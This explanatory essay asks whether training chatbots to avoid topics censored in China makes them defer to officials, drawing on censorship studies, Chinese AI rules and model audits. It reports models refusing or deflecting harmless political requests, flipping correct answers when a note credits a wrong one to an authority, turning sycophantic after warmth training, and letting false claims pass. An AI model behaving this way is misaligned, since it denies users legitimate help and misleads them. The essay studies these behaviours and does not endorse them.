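# Does training a language model to avoid specific topics make it defer more to authority?

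## The question and how it could be tested

Some companies train their language models to avoid particular subjects. The clearest cases come from China, whose rules for generative AI prohibit output that threatens national unity, social stability or the authority of the government. Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe in *Position* how chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

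Suppose a user asks such a model about the 1989 protests and it refuses to answer. She then pastes in two texts about a drug and asks which to believe. One is a health ministry's statement that the drug works, and the other reports a large randomised trial that found no benefit. The drug is unrelated to the protests and is not a censored topic, but the training that made the model refuse the first question might also have made it more likely to side with the ministry.

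A content restriction is training or filtering that stops a model from answering on chosen subjects, or makes it give a prescribed answer. If the restriction affects only those subjects, users lose only the model's help with them. If it makes the model defer more to officials and rely less on evidence, it also worsens the answers that doctors, engineers and students get on other subjects, without a refusal to alert them. The amount of training is not trivial. Ball and Hackemann cite a press report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

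### Training a finished model further

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It learns to assign these probabilities during pretraining, from a vast body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues a prompt instead of answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on prompts paired with the replies they want. Fine-tuning is called narrow when the pairs cover one task or subject.

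A training pair for a restriction might consist of the prompt "What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" and the reply "I can't discuss that topic." The training program computes a cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over the tokens of the wanted reply, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum being averaged, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Pretraining uses the same loss, but here the program computes it only on the reply, so that the model learns to produce replies and not questions.

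The training pair contains no reason for the refusal. Many changes to the weights would lower the loss about equally well. The model could learn a rule about 1989, a rule about Chinese politics, or a general habit of caution. The loss alone does not determine which it learns, so the question needs experiments.

Most researchers who run such experiments lack the resources to retrain every weight of a large model, so they commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) survey in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, X and Y, whose product is added to W, so that the layer computes with W + XYᵀ. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 32, this reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to 262,144. The adapter is often 1–2% of the size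 of the model. Even a small adapter can have broad effects because it is active on every prompt, including those unrelated to the topics the model was trained to avoid.

Some training methods therefore add a penalty for changing the model's behavior on harmless prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. They used cross-entropy on the requests it should refuse and a KL penalty on harmless prompts. The KL penalty measures how far the model in training has drifted from the original. At each position in a reply, the program takes the original model's probability p₀ and the new probability p for every possible next token, and adds up p₀ × log(p₀/p). The sum is zero where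 the two models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge. The original's probabilities are easy to get because switching off the adapter restores the original model.

How often the model wrongly refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on which harmless prompts are included in training under the KL penalty. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained on refusals alone, refusal of the targeted requests rose from 9% to 85%, but refusal of harmless prompts that merely contain dangerous-looking words rose from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, they added harmless political prompts under the KL penalty, each written to closely resemble a prompt the model should refuse. Refusal of new harmless prompts of this kind fell from 33% to 4%, while refusal of their harmful counterparts fell only from 92% to 88%. However, the penalty acts directly only on the prompts in its training set. If that set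 contains no disputes between ministries and trials, the model's handling of them may still change.

### Refusal, deflection and the official line

A refusal is an explicit statement that the model will not answer or help. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes afresh. They attribute the first two to filters outside the model and the third to fine-tuning. The distinction matters here because only a restriction trained into the model's weights, not an outside filter, could change how the model evaluates a drug trial.

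A model deflects when it withholds the requested help without saying so. It might point to official channels, or describe the architecture of Tiananmen Square. Silent omission also counts as deflection, and Noels and colleagues give the example of a description of Stalin that leaves out accusations of genocide. An audit that counts only refusals will miss deflection, and may miss more of it in some languages than in others. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese-developed models shift from refusal towards deflection when users write in Chinese.

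An official-line answer states a government's position as fact. A reply asserting that Taiwan is a province of the People's Republic makes a claim about the world, whereas a refusal such as "I can't discuss that topic" does not. This difference bears directly on the ministry and the trial, because training on thousands of official-line answers would teach the model to repeat what one authority holds. If any kind of restriction teaches trust in officials, official-line answers seem the most likely to do it.

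### Five things that "deference" can mean

People who say a censored model "defers to authority" may mean any of five outcomes. A model can show one without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

An increase in refusals is the easiest effect to count, but a model that refuses more does not necessarily favour a government. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models often refuse to help organise collective action even when it is peaceful and supports the government.

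A model can still favour a government after it stops refusing questions. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested a Qwen model that other users had edited to remove the direction in its internal activations that produces refusals. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and so has a side in the dispute over Taiwan's status. The edited model no longer refused any question about 1989. It still affirmed, in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and it used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as its own wording.

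Source deference means accepting a claim because an official or trusted source makes it, against the available evidence. Models show it even on non-political questions. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the eight, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had otherwise got right. The American model Grok-4.20 changed 87.5% of these answers, while Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro changed 0.6%. Training to avoid topics such as Tiananmen does not explain that difference.

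Rule deference means obeying a rule or a superior's order without considering whether it is justified. Kumar and Chopra point out that an AI agent could ignore new orders in a document but still believe the document's false claims. The reverse is just as easy to imagine. A clinic's booking assistant might follow the rule that only a supervisor can move appointments, even for a patient in an emergency, yet correctly believe the trial over the ministry.

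Less honesty is different again. A model is less honest when it withholds or contradicts something that its other answers show it can get right. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) documents a mild form. Language models object to a false statement less often when it comes up inside a request for information than when a user asks them to check it. The model has no need of a government, a rule or an official source to let an error pass. (Authority does make matters worse: models object less to an error credited to a textbook than to the same error credited to a friend.)

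The opening case about the drug concerns source deference, but much of the evidence on censored models concerns refusal and favour towards a government. Applying that evidence to the drug case requires a further argument.

### Three rival predictions

One prediction is that the training changes the model's behavior only on the restricted topics. The model would learn a rule like "if the prompt concerns 1989, refuse", which is enough to lower the loss, and a KL penalty would discourage broader changes. The restricted model and an otherwise identical unrestricted model would then give the same answer about the drug.

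Another possibility is that the restriction spreads to similar subjects. López-Ávila and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused harmless political prompts, which is a spread of this kind, but only of refusal. A model trained to give the official line on Tiananmen might likewise begin to accept Chinese government statistics, or official accounts of protests in other countries, while its answers about drug trials stay the same.

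The boldest prediction is that the restriction changes a general disposition. The training replies sound like a cautious official, and the easiest way for the model to produce them may be to become more like one on every topic. Two precedents suggest this is not far-fetched. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to sound warmer also made them more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. The second precedent is emergent misalignment, which *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) defines as broad though uneven misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. Both show that training on a narrow set of examples can change behaviour well beyond the subject of those examples, but neither involves censorship, so it remains open whether training on refusals about 1989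 has this effect.

### A measure of source deference

To choose among these predictions, a researcher needs a number that would move if source deference moved and would stay put if the model merely became easier to sway. The following measure adapts the test by Kumar and Chopra. Take the questions that a model answers correctly with no note attached. Ask each one again with a note that attributes a wrong answer to an official source, and once more with the same note attributed to an anonymous one. Then

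D = (share of correct answers flipped by the official note) − (share flipped by the anonymous note).

The subtraction removes the model's readiness to follow any note at all. The effect of the restriction is the change in D after restricted training, minus the change in D in a matched control, a copy of the model trained the same way on comparable data without the restriction. All the numbers in this example are invented:

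| Model | Flipped by official note | Flipped by anonymous note | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| After restricted training | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| After control training | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Restricted training raised D by 0.15 and control training raised it by 0.02, so the effect of the restriction is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. This means that for every 100 questions the model can answer correctly, the restriction increases the gap between yielding to officials and yielding to strangers by 13 questions.

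The calculation needs a control because almost any further training changes a model somewhat. In the study of warm models, a keyword search of answers to 14,000 medical exam questions found 633 refusals from the original Llama-70B, 50 from the version trained to be warm and 710 from a version trained to be cold. Without the cold version, a reader could attribute the drop to retraining itself. For a content restriction, the choice of control also determines what the effect means. Comparing the restricted model with a control that answers questions about 1989 openly isolates the effect of the restriction as a whole. If the control instead refuses questions about beekeeping, both models have learned to refuse, so the comparison isolates the effect of the restriction being political.

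D also has weaknesses. It would rise if training made the model more suspicious of strangers but no more trusting of officials, so any report of D should include both shares. Training can also change which questions the model answers correctly, so a fair comparison uses only questions that all three versions get right. Finally, a model that ignored every note would score zero, even though ignoring the official source is a mistake when that source is right. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) presents a useful design for this problem, a benchmark that varies independently whether a claim is true and whether its citation is real. Researchers could similarly attribute both true and false notes to both official and anonymous sources.

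A trivia question with a note attached is also simpler than a case in which a ministry contradicts a trial. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, come closer to that case. They challenged four models on twelve health claims and paired each of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with each of four grades of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200. Their "authority substitution rate" is the share of weak-evidence comparisons in which the more prestigious source moves the model's opinion further. For GPT-4o it was 1.00 on a claim about ice baths and 0.25 on one about genetically modified food. But the rate counts movement in either direction, and the source and the study always support the same claim, whereas for the user with the drug they conflict. To reproduce her case, a researcher would put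 the trial report into every prompt, have the ministry or the stranger contradict it, and score the answer that the trial supports as correct.

Where the effect appears matters as much as its size. If the training changes the model's behavior only on the restricted topics, the effect should be near zero on everything else. If the change spreads to similar subjects, the effect should be large for questions about Chinese politics, smaller for politics elsewhere and absent for medicine. If the model has become more deferential in general, the effect should appear in medicine and trivia too. An experiment that measured D only on political questions could therefore find an effect of 0.13 without showing whether the model also defers more on medical questions.

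## What state censors target

The effect of a content restriction on a model depends on the training examples, which depend on what the state wants suppressed. A model trained to refuse all criticism of officials would learn something close to deference, but one trained to refuse to help a crowd assemble would learn something else. For China, there is good evidence about which of these is closer to what the state suppresses, because censors on Chinese social media delete posts after publication and outsiders can count the deletions.

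### Counting deleted posts

Chinese websites employ their own censors, who read posts by hand and remove most of the offending ones within a day. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 sites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could remove them, and later checked whether each post was still there. They chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, collected 3,674,698 posts and analyzed a random sample of 127,283.

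They compared two theories of what censors remove. The first, which they call state critique, is that censors remove whatever makes the government look bad. The second is that censors remove posts about events with collective-action potential, meaning events that might bring people together outside the government's control, whichever side the posts take.

A topic's sensitivity predicted little about how often censors deleted posts on it. They deleted 24% of posts on topics that the researchers had rated highly sensitive, 17% on medium topics and 16% on topics like the video game. The type of event people were posting about was a much better predictor. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of posting and traced each to a real-world event. They counted an event as having collective-action potential if it involved a protest or an organised crowd offline, concerned someone who had organised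 such action before, or touched on nationalist feeling of a kind that had already brought people onto the streets. For each burst, they took the share of posts deleted during it and subtracted the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted it. They removed about 80% of posts on Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou, and about 10% of posts on the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, whether the posts were critical or supportive. One deleted post condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's rules on compensation for demolished homes. Censors also deleted a rumour that iodised salt protects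 against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had set off a rush to buy salt. They left online a post that accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of constitutional democracy and said that political reform had stopped after Tiananmen. Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss those same events, so the restriction on models is wider than the one King and colleagues observed on posts.

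The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which censors deleted at a high rate whether or not there was a burst.

The study covers only posts that reached the web, so it misses posts that a keyword filter blocked beforehand and anything people were too frightened to write.

### Planting posts

To get around the filter problem, the same researchers wrote 1,200 posts of their own for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted the posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. The posts were about real events then in the news. Four of the events had collective-action potential, including a village protest over land taken for a golf course and a funeral that drew protesters after a Tibetan woman set herself on fire. Eight others, such as a stock market crash and fines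 for driving through yellow lights, did not.

Each account submitted two posts per round, and their positions were assigned at random. One account might support the government on the golf course and attack it on the traffic fines, while another did the reverse. The same assistants wrote all four kinds of post, kept them to between 100 and 200 characters and used the same keywords on both sides. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Attacking the government instead of supporting it had an effect close to zero. Of the twelve estimates, one per event, six were above zero and six were below.

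In the same experiment, censorship did not clearly increase for posts about a protest march in Hong Kong, a protest that took place only online, or corruption among senior officials. In a separate count of real posts about Xi Jinping's visit to a Beijing bun shop, censors removed 18% of the posts critical of Xi and 14% of the supportive ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

The selectivity came almost entirely from the human censors who read posts after publication, and the filters were far cruder. Two thirds of the sites held some posts for review before publishing them. They held 40% of the posts the researchers planted, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all the planted posts were never public. The words most typical of held posts included "masses", "government", "law" and "corruption". As a result, the filters caught slightly more posts that supported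 the government than posts that attacked it. For example, supporters of a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than its critics did, because they were praising the fight against it.

### Why rulers would tolerate criticism

A post saying that a mayor takes bribes is useful to the mayor's superiors, who cannot learn about the bribes from an election and will not hear about them from the mayor. If they then dismiss the mayor, the government looks responsive, and King and colleagues argue that this does more to prevent unrest than deleting the complaint would.

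A post saying that the neighbours will meet outside the town hall on Saturday helps people guess how many others will come. Their decision to join depends on that guess, because a protest is dangerous when few people come and much safer when thousands do. Under repression the guess is hard to make, since people hide what they think. Liu and colleagues, who base their tests of language models on this theory, note that it implies a government may also fear a rally in its own favour, because anyone who can fill a square with supporters without official help could later fill it with opponents.

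If this account is right, censors have little interest in making people believe officials. They delete posts about certain events even when those posts repeat the official view.

### How secure is the finding?

The claim that censors tolerate criticism is the more disputed half of the thesis. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official consultations, in which the government had asked the public to criticise its proposals. Leaving those posts up is weak evidence of how censors treat criticism the government did not request. After reanalysing the aggregate data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky favour a more conservative version of the thesis.

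The 2014 experiment only partly addresses this objection. It randomized whether each account praised or criticized the government, but not whether the government wanted to hear about the event. Some of the eight events without collective-action potential were policies on which the government may have wanted opinions. It probably did not want them on others, such as a disciplinary investigation of a provincial vice-governor or a rape case involving the son of a well-known army performer, yet criticism was censored no more often than support in those cases too. Consultation might explain why censors spared criticism of the one-child policy, but it cannot explain why they deleted praise of the government after the Fuzhou bombing.

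*Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) reports a different line between permitted and censored content. In its survey experiment, about 60 Chinese media professionals were inclined to pass complaints about public services and to block anything that questioned the Party's right to lead. Content that did both was far more likely to be blocked. This fits poorly with the uncensored posts on one-party rule that King and colleagues collected, but their study recorded what happened to blog posts, while the media professionals said what they would do with hypothetical material.

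Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, analyzed 8,427 internal log entries leaked by a former employee of Sina Weibo, then China's largest microblogging service. Some entries were instructions to staff to delete or hide posts, and others were instructions to report a user to the company's government liaisons in Beijing. In the 2012 logs, the best predictor of an instruction to report was a mention of the user's influence, such as a large following. Extreme or inciting language and a high number of reposts also predicted reporting. Whether the content concerned collective action, the government or local corruption was not a significant predictor.

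According to one entry, for example, during a taxi strike in Hangzhou in August 2012, staff were to let the news circulate, but hide any post that appealed to drivers in other cities and report its author. In another case, which concerned a rumour that a television host had taken American citizenship, they were to delete small users' posts and report the big users.

Reporting a user is different from deleting a post, so the logs do not directly contradict the deletion counts. A post's content could determine whether it is deleted, while a user's influence determines whether the police visit. But the Hangzhou entry conflicts with the strong form of the 2013 theory, on which censors remove everything about a collective-action event, because the censors there distinguished news of a strike from a call to join it.

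Censorship looks least selective in studies of keyword lists. Around the Communist Party's congress in 2017, the messaging app WeChat blocked combinations of words that referred to government policies and the Party's own ideological concepts, so it could also block messages that supported the government. Combinations about Xi were blocked at higher rates than others and for longer. These results differ from those of the deletion studies partly because a filter cannot read a post the way a censor can. The dates may also explain part of the difference, since the deletion counts, the planted posts and the Weibo logs all date from between 2011 and 2014. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) themselves note in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* that Chinese censorship varies by platform, by place and over time.

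Evidence from other countries suggests that censors target both coordination and influence. *Selective Control* (2022), a comparison across democracies and non-democracies, finds that severe censorship falls more often on outlets and journalists who have wide audiences, who cover collective action, or whose owners are domestic. The finding about wide audiences matches the Weibo logs, and the finding about collective action matches the deletion counts. Domestic ownership may matter because an owner who lives in the country is much easier to punish.

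On a cautious reading, Chinese censors treated coordination as the main threat, watched influential people closely, and tolerated a good deal of criticism, though less than the 2013 study suggests and perhaps less today than then.

### Friction, distraction and guidance

Censors use other methods besides deletion. Margaret Roberts, the third author of the studies above, argued in 2018 that much censorship works through friction. In Liu and colleagues' summary, making information harder to find deters most people, even if a determined minority can get around the barrier. Most people who could read about 1989 by installing special software will not bother. A chatbot that declines to answer adds this kind of friction.

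The government also posts comments of its own online. For the 2017 study, King and colleagues analysed 2,341 leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district in Jiangxi province, which contained 43,757 posts that officials wrote while posing as ordinary people. In most of them, the officials cheered for China, the Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. They avoided controversial subjects and almost never argued with the government's critics, although journalists and academics had mostly assumed that they did. The researchers estimate that the government produces about 448 million of these comments a year and conclude that their purpose is to change the subject, much as a chatbot does when it deflects a question.

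Traditional media get more explicit instructions. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and found that over the years the authorities banned fewer reports and guided more of them. This shift is relevant to deference because a model trained on guided reporting would learn to answer with the official line.

### The rules for AI services

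*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, undermines national unity and social stability, or harms the nation's image. Providers must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal output by screening it and retraining the model.

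The rules still reflect the old concern with coordination. Under Article 17, services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration. But Article 4 prohibits much more than content that helps people coordinate. For example, posts arguing that the one-child policy was cruel survived censorship in 2011, but a cautious lawyer could say that an essay making the same argument harms the nation's image, even though it doesn't organise anyone.

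In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document that turns the prohibitions into tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test what the model says, and two smaller banks to test when it refuses.

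| Bank | Minimum size | Subjects | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 risks in the first two groups | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroes; personal matters such as gender, age, occupation and health | Refuses at most 5% |

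The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. With 300 from each, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 from the first bank and at most 15 from the second. The press report that Ball and Hackemann cite gives a figure of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, far above the minimum of 500, so developers may prepare many more than the document requires. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over the document's role on 1 November 2025.

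The second threshold is an official limit on over-refusal. Without it, a provider could pass the first test with a model that declined every question. The subjects that a model must not refuse include China's political system and history, on which a frank answer may break Article 4. If the model can neither refuse such a question nor answer it freely, the developer has to train it to give an approved answer. The limit on refusals may therefore increase the number of answers in the training data that defer to the official line.

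The regulator continues enforcement after models are released. According to Pan and Xu, its audits focus on how reliably models give appropriate responses to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

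In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, a comparison of four Chinese models from early 2024, Yu thinks approved services probably comply by combining fine-tuning on approved values with a keyword filter that makes the user restart the conversation. Only the fine-tuning is relevant to deference. DeepSeek's technical report described a group of twenty people who wrote test cases for its safety categories.

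### What a faithful training set would contain

A developer who wanted to reproduce only the censors' behaviour of 2011 to 2014 would train a model on pairs of requests that differ only in whether they help people gather. The model would refuse to write a leaflet calling residents to a march against a chemical plant, but would write a furious letter to the environment ministry about the same plant. It would also refuse to write a leaflet for a march in support of the ministry. The training set would also include refusals to produce pornography or criticise censorship.

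Very little in such a training set would teach the model to trust officials, because some replies would attack the government and others would decline to support it. Any general lesson the model learned would more likely be about crowds than about authority.

No developer could build this set exactly. Social media censors respond to events, often within hours, and relax when the burst is over. A model's weights stay fixed between training runs, so a developer has to decide in advance which subjects might become dangerous and restrict them all. A model also normally has no information about how many followers a user has, which mattered a great deal in the Weibo logs. A restriction in the weights must therefore apply to everyone at all times, and it will tend to cover whole topics rather than the single events that the censors dealt with.

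The legal rules widen the range of targets further. A training set that followed Article 4 and the tests would contain refusals on subversion and separatism, approved answers on the political system and history, and ordinary helpful answers about geography or festivals. The approved answers are the most likely to teach source deference because they repeat the official line. Their share of the set would be a better indicator of the risk than the number of refusals, but developers do not publish these data.

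### Why a company may restrict more than the state asks

A company has a reason to block too much when it is penalized for what it lets through but faces little penalty for what it blocks by mistake. Legal scholars call this overblocking collateral censorship, and Liu and colleagues apply the idea to model developers.

The arithmetic is simple. Let q be the probability that answering a question breaks the rules, L the cost of a violation, and c the cost of refusing a harmless question. Answering has an expected cost of qL and refusing one of (1 − q)c, so refusal is cheaper whenever

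q > c / (c + L).

Suppose a needless refusal costs the company 5 yuan in lost business and a violation costs it 995 yuan in expected penalties (both figures are invented). Refusing then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a violation is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so the company should refuse a question even when it is 99% sure that the answer would be acceptable.

The 2014 experiment showed a similar pattern. Government-run sites held back the largest share of posts for review, followed by state-owned enterprises and then private sites. King and colleagues explain this order by the penalties. A government employee who lets a dangerous post through can be fired immediately, while the state rarely uses its power to close a private site, and private sites need users. The rules were also vague. The researchers' interviews found a great deal of uncertainty about what the state required,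 particularly at smaller companies, and this uncertainty raises q for every question near the limit of what is allowed.

Commercial pressure pushes companies to censor less. China Digital Times reports in *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* that the Weibo logs show a company trying to appease the censors while encouraging its users to keep posting. Gallagher and Miller find that Weibo and its rival Tencent delayed or even disobeyed directives when that gave them an edge over competitors. In the formula, this pressure makes c larger, which raises the threshold. The 5% limit on over-refusal also raises it, since a model that refuses too often may fail its assessment.

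But that limit applies only to subjects in the test bank, such as Chinese history and customs. The listed headings do not cover a question about how French unions organise a strike, or a request to draft a petition to a school. A company could train its model to refuse such requests without risking failure on the test, though it might annoy customers.

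## Audits of released models on political questions

A model that kept to the censors' boundary between coordination and criticism would refuse to help organise a petition in Shanghai but would help with the same petition in Toronto. If a released model refuses much more than that, either its developer trained it on a wider list of requests or its refusals have spread beyond that list. Researchers audit for such refusals by sending released models large sets of political requests and classifying the replies.

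### One request in three countries

Liu and colleagues ran the audit best suited to this question. They wrote 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests cover 18 policies, such as a minimum wage or voter identification, with twelve versions for each policy. The versions combine three settings (China, a foreign democracy and an invented place), two positions (for and against the government's policy) and two kinds of activity. The citizen wants either to organise other people, for example in a petition drive, strike or boycott, or to state an opinion alone, for example in a newspaper article. Only the names of the two cities and the government differ between settings, so "Beijing and Shanghai" becomes "Washington and Atlanta" or the fictional "Kingsport and Fairhaven".

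They sent these requests, in English, to four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open ones. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of the identical requests about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented places. Each model received all three versions, so a general reluctance to help with politics cannot explain the gap. The American models also refused requests about China more often, at 22.9%, compared with none about foreign democracies and 0.3% about invented places.

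Asking for help with organising also raised the Chinese models' refusal rate across all settings, by 27.1 percentage points (from 32.6% to 59.7%), while opposing the government raised it by 15.0 points. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 23.6% of requests to voice support. The theory that censors fear coordination predicts this difference, which a restriction that only protected the government from criticism would not produce.

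The models were also more likely to refuse non-political requests when these involved organising, such as help with a charity book drive for a library, but only by 8 points. Most of the effect therefore seems to be political. This is uncertain, because the comparison covers only four models, and a test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.26.

The averages also hide large differences between the four models.

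| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Points added by organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |

DeepSeek refused organising and opinion requests about equally often, so its refusals depend on the country, not on the censors' distinction between coordination and criticism. The foreign average is 24%, but it would be about 12% without Doubao. Three of the models are therefore fairly likely to help a user with a strike in Seattle or a petition in Toronto, while Doubao is fairly unlikely to.

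### Refusing criticism that the models recognise as harmless

The Chinese models depart most clearly from the censors' boundary when asked for criticism that doesn't try to organise anyone. They refused 41.7% of requests simply to express opposition to a government policy, for instance in an opinion piece that weighs the data and answers opposing arguments. The American models refused almost no opinion requests of either kind.

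The 41.7% figure covers equal numbers of requests from all three settings. If the models had refused all of these requests about China and none of the others, the figure would be 33.3%, so they must have refused at least one in eight of the requests to criticise a foreign or fictional government. Chinese censors have little reason to care about some of those requests, such as one for an opinion piece on protest zones in Portugal.

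Liu and colleagues tested whether the four models could tell criticism from mobilisation by giving them the same requests in Chinese and asking them only to classify each one. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled the opinion requests as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Yet these three models had earlier refused 20.6% of the requests they labelled non-mobilising. The rate was 35.1% for DeepSeek and 7.9% for Kimi. This comparison is provisional because the labels come from the Chinese versions of the requests and the refusals from the English ones.

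Doubao, by contrast, refused even to classify 61 of the 72 prompts about organising in China, although it classified all the non-political prompts.

Three of the four models, then, can still judge what a request is for despite the restriction. This is mildly reassuring for the user with the ministry's statement and the drug trial, because it shows that a model can refuse far too much and still assess a text correctly when asked. But classifying a petition is easier than deciding between an official claim and contrary evidence, and no official source had given the models a wrong label.

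Liu and colleagues offer three explanations for the models' broad refusals, but their data is not enough to distinguish between them. Developers may be deliberately overblocking to avoid penalties. Ordinary safety training, on subjects such as violence, may have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive. Or the models may have learned the pattern from their training data, which includes state media.

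These explanations have different implications for deference. If developers put foreign opinion pieces on the list of things to refuse, the models are only refusing what they were trained to refuse. If safety training is responsible, refusal has generalized, but not from the political restriction. A fourth possibility is that training on a narrow set of Chinese topics taught the models to refuse political requests in general. This would matter most for the question of deference, but it would produce the same refusals as the other explanations.

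### Deflection in Chinese

Liu and colleagues found that 23% of the Chinese models' answers to the Chinese-language requests were deflections, compared with 2% in English. Some referred the user to official channels, and others gave a little help with heavy qualifications. The effect of organising was about the same in both languages. The gap between China and foreign democracies was 62 points in English and 18 in Chinese, but the Chinese figure rose to 32 when the researchers counted deflections as failures to help.

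In one example, Kimi gave a practical plan when asked in English to help organise a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it directed the user to officially approved channels and reminded them that citizens may express their opinions in accordance with the law.

The replies in this audit that come closest to deference tell a citizen with a complaint to take it to the authorities and not to the neighbours. This is advice about what to do rather than a claim about what is true. A model could send everyone with a complaint to the complaints office and still report accurately that the office ignores most complaints.

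### Comparing Chinese and American models

Comparing models by country of origin is less informative than it appears. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 58 harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election or planning a coup, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as help with hacking. If Chinese models are especially restrictive about politics, the gap between them and American models should be wider on the political requests than on the non-political ones.

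| | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models refused | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| American models refused | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| Gap | 24.1 points | 5.7 points |

The political gap is 18.4 points wider, but about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). The result also depends on two lenient American models. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 20.7% of political requests and GPT-4o 60.3%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly 90%, much like the Chinese models. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the difference falls to −0.9 points.

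The gap is much clearer when the questions ask for facts about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each for most models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English than between Chinese and American models, which suggests that censored Chinese-language training text does not fully explain the gap.

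The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 of the 145 questions that dealt with subjects people in China may discuss, such as regulations and the official biographies of leaders. This is some evidence that the restriction does not spread far beyond its intended topics, at least for refusals. As a counterexample, Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong. Nobody would deliberately forbid that question, but this is a single case, and a crude filter could have caused the refusal as easily as training could.

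### Wrong answers and missing words

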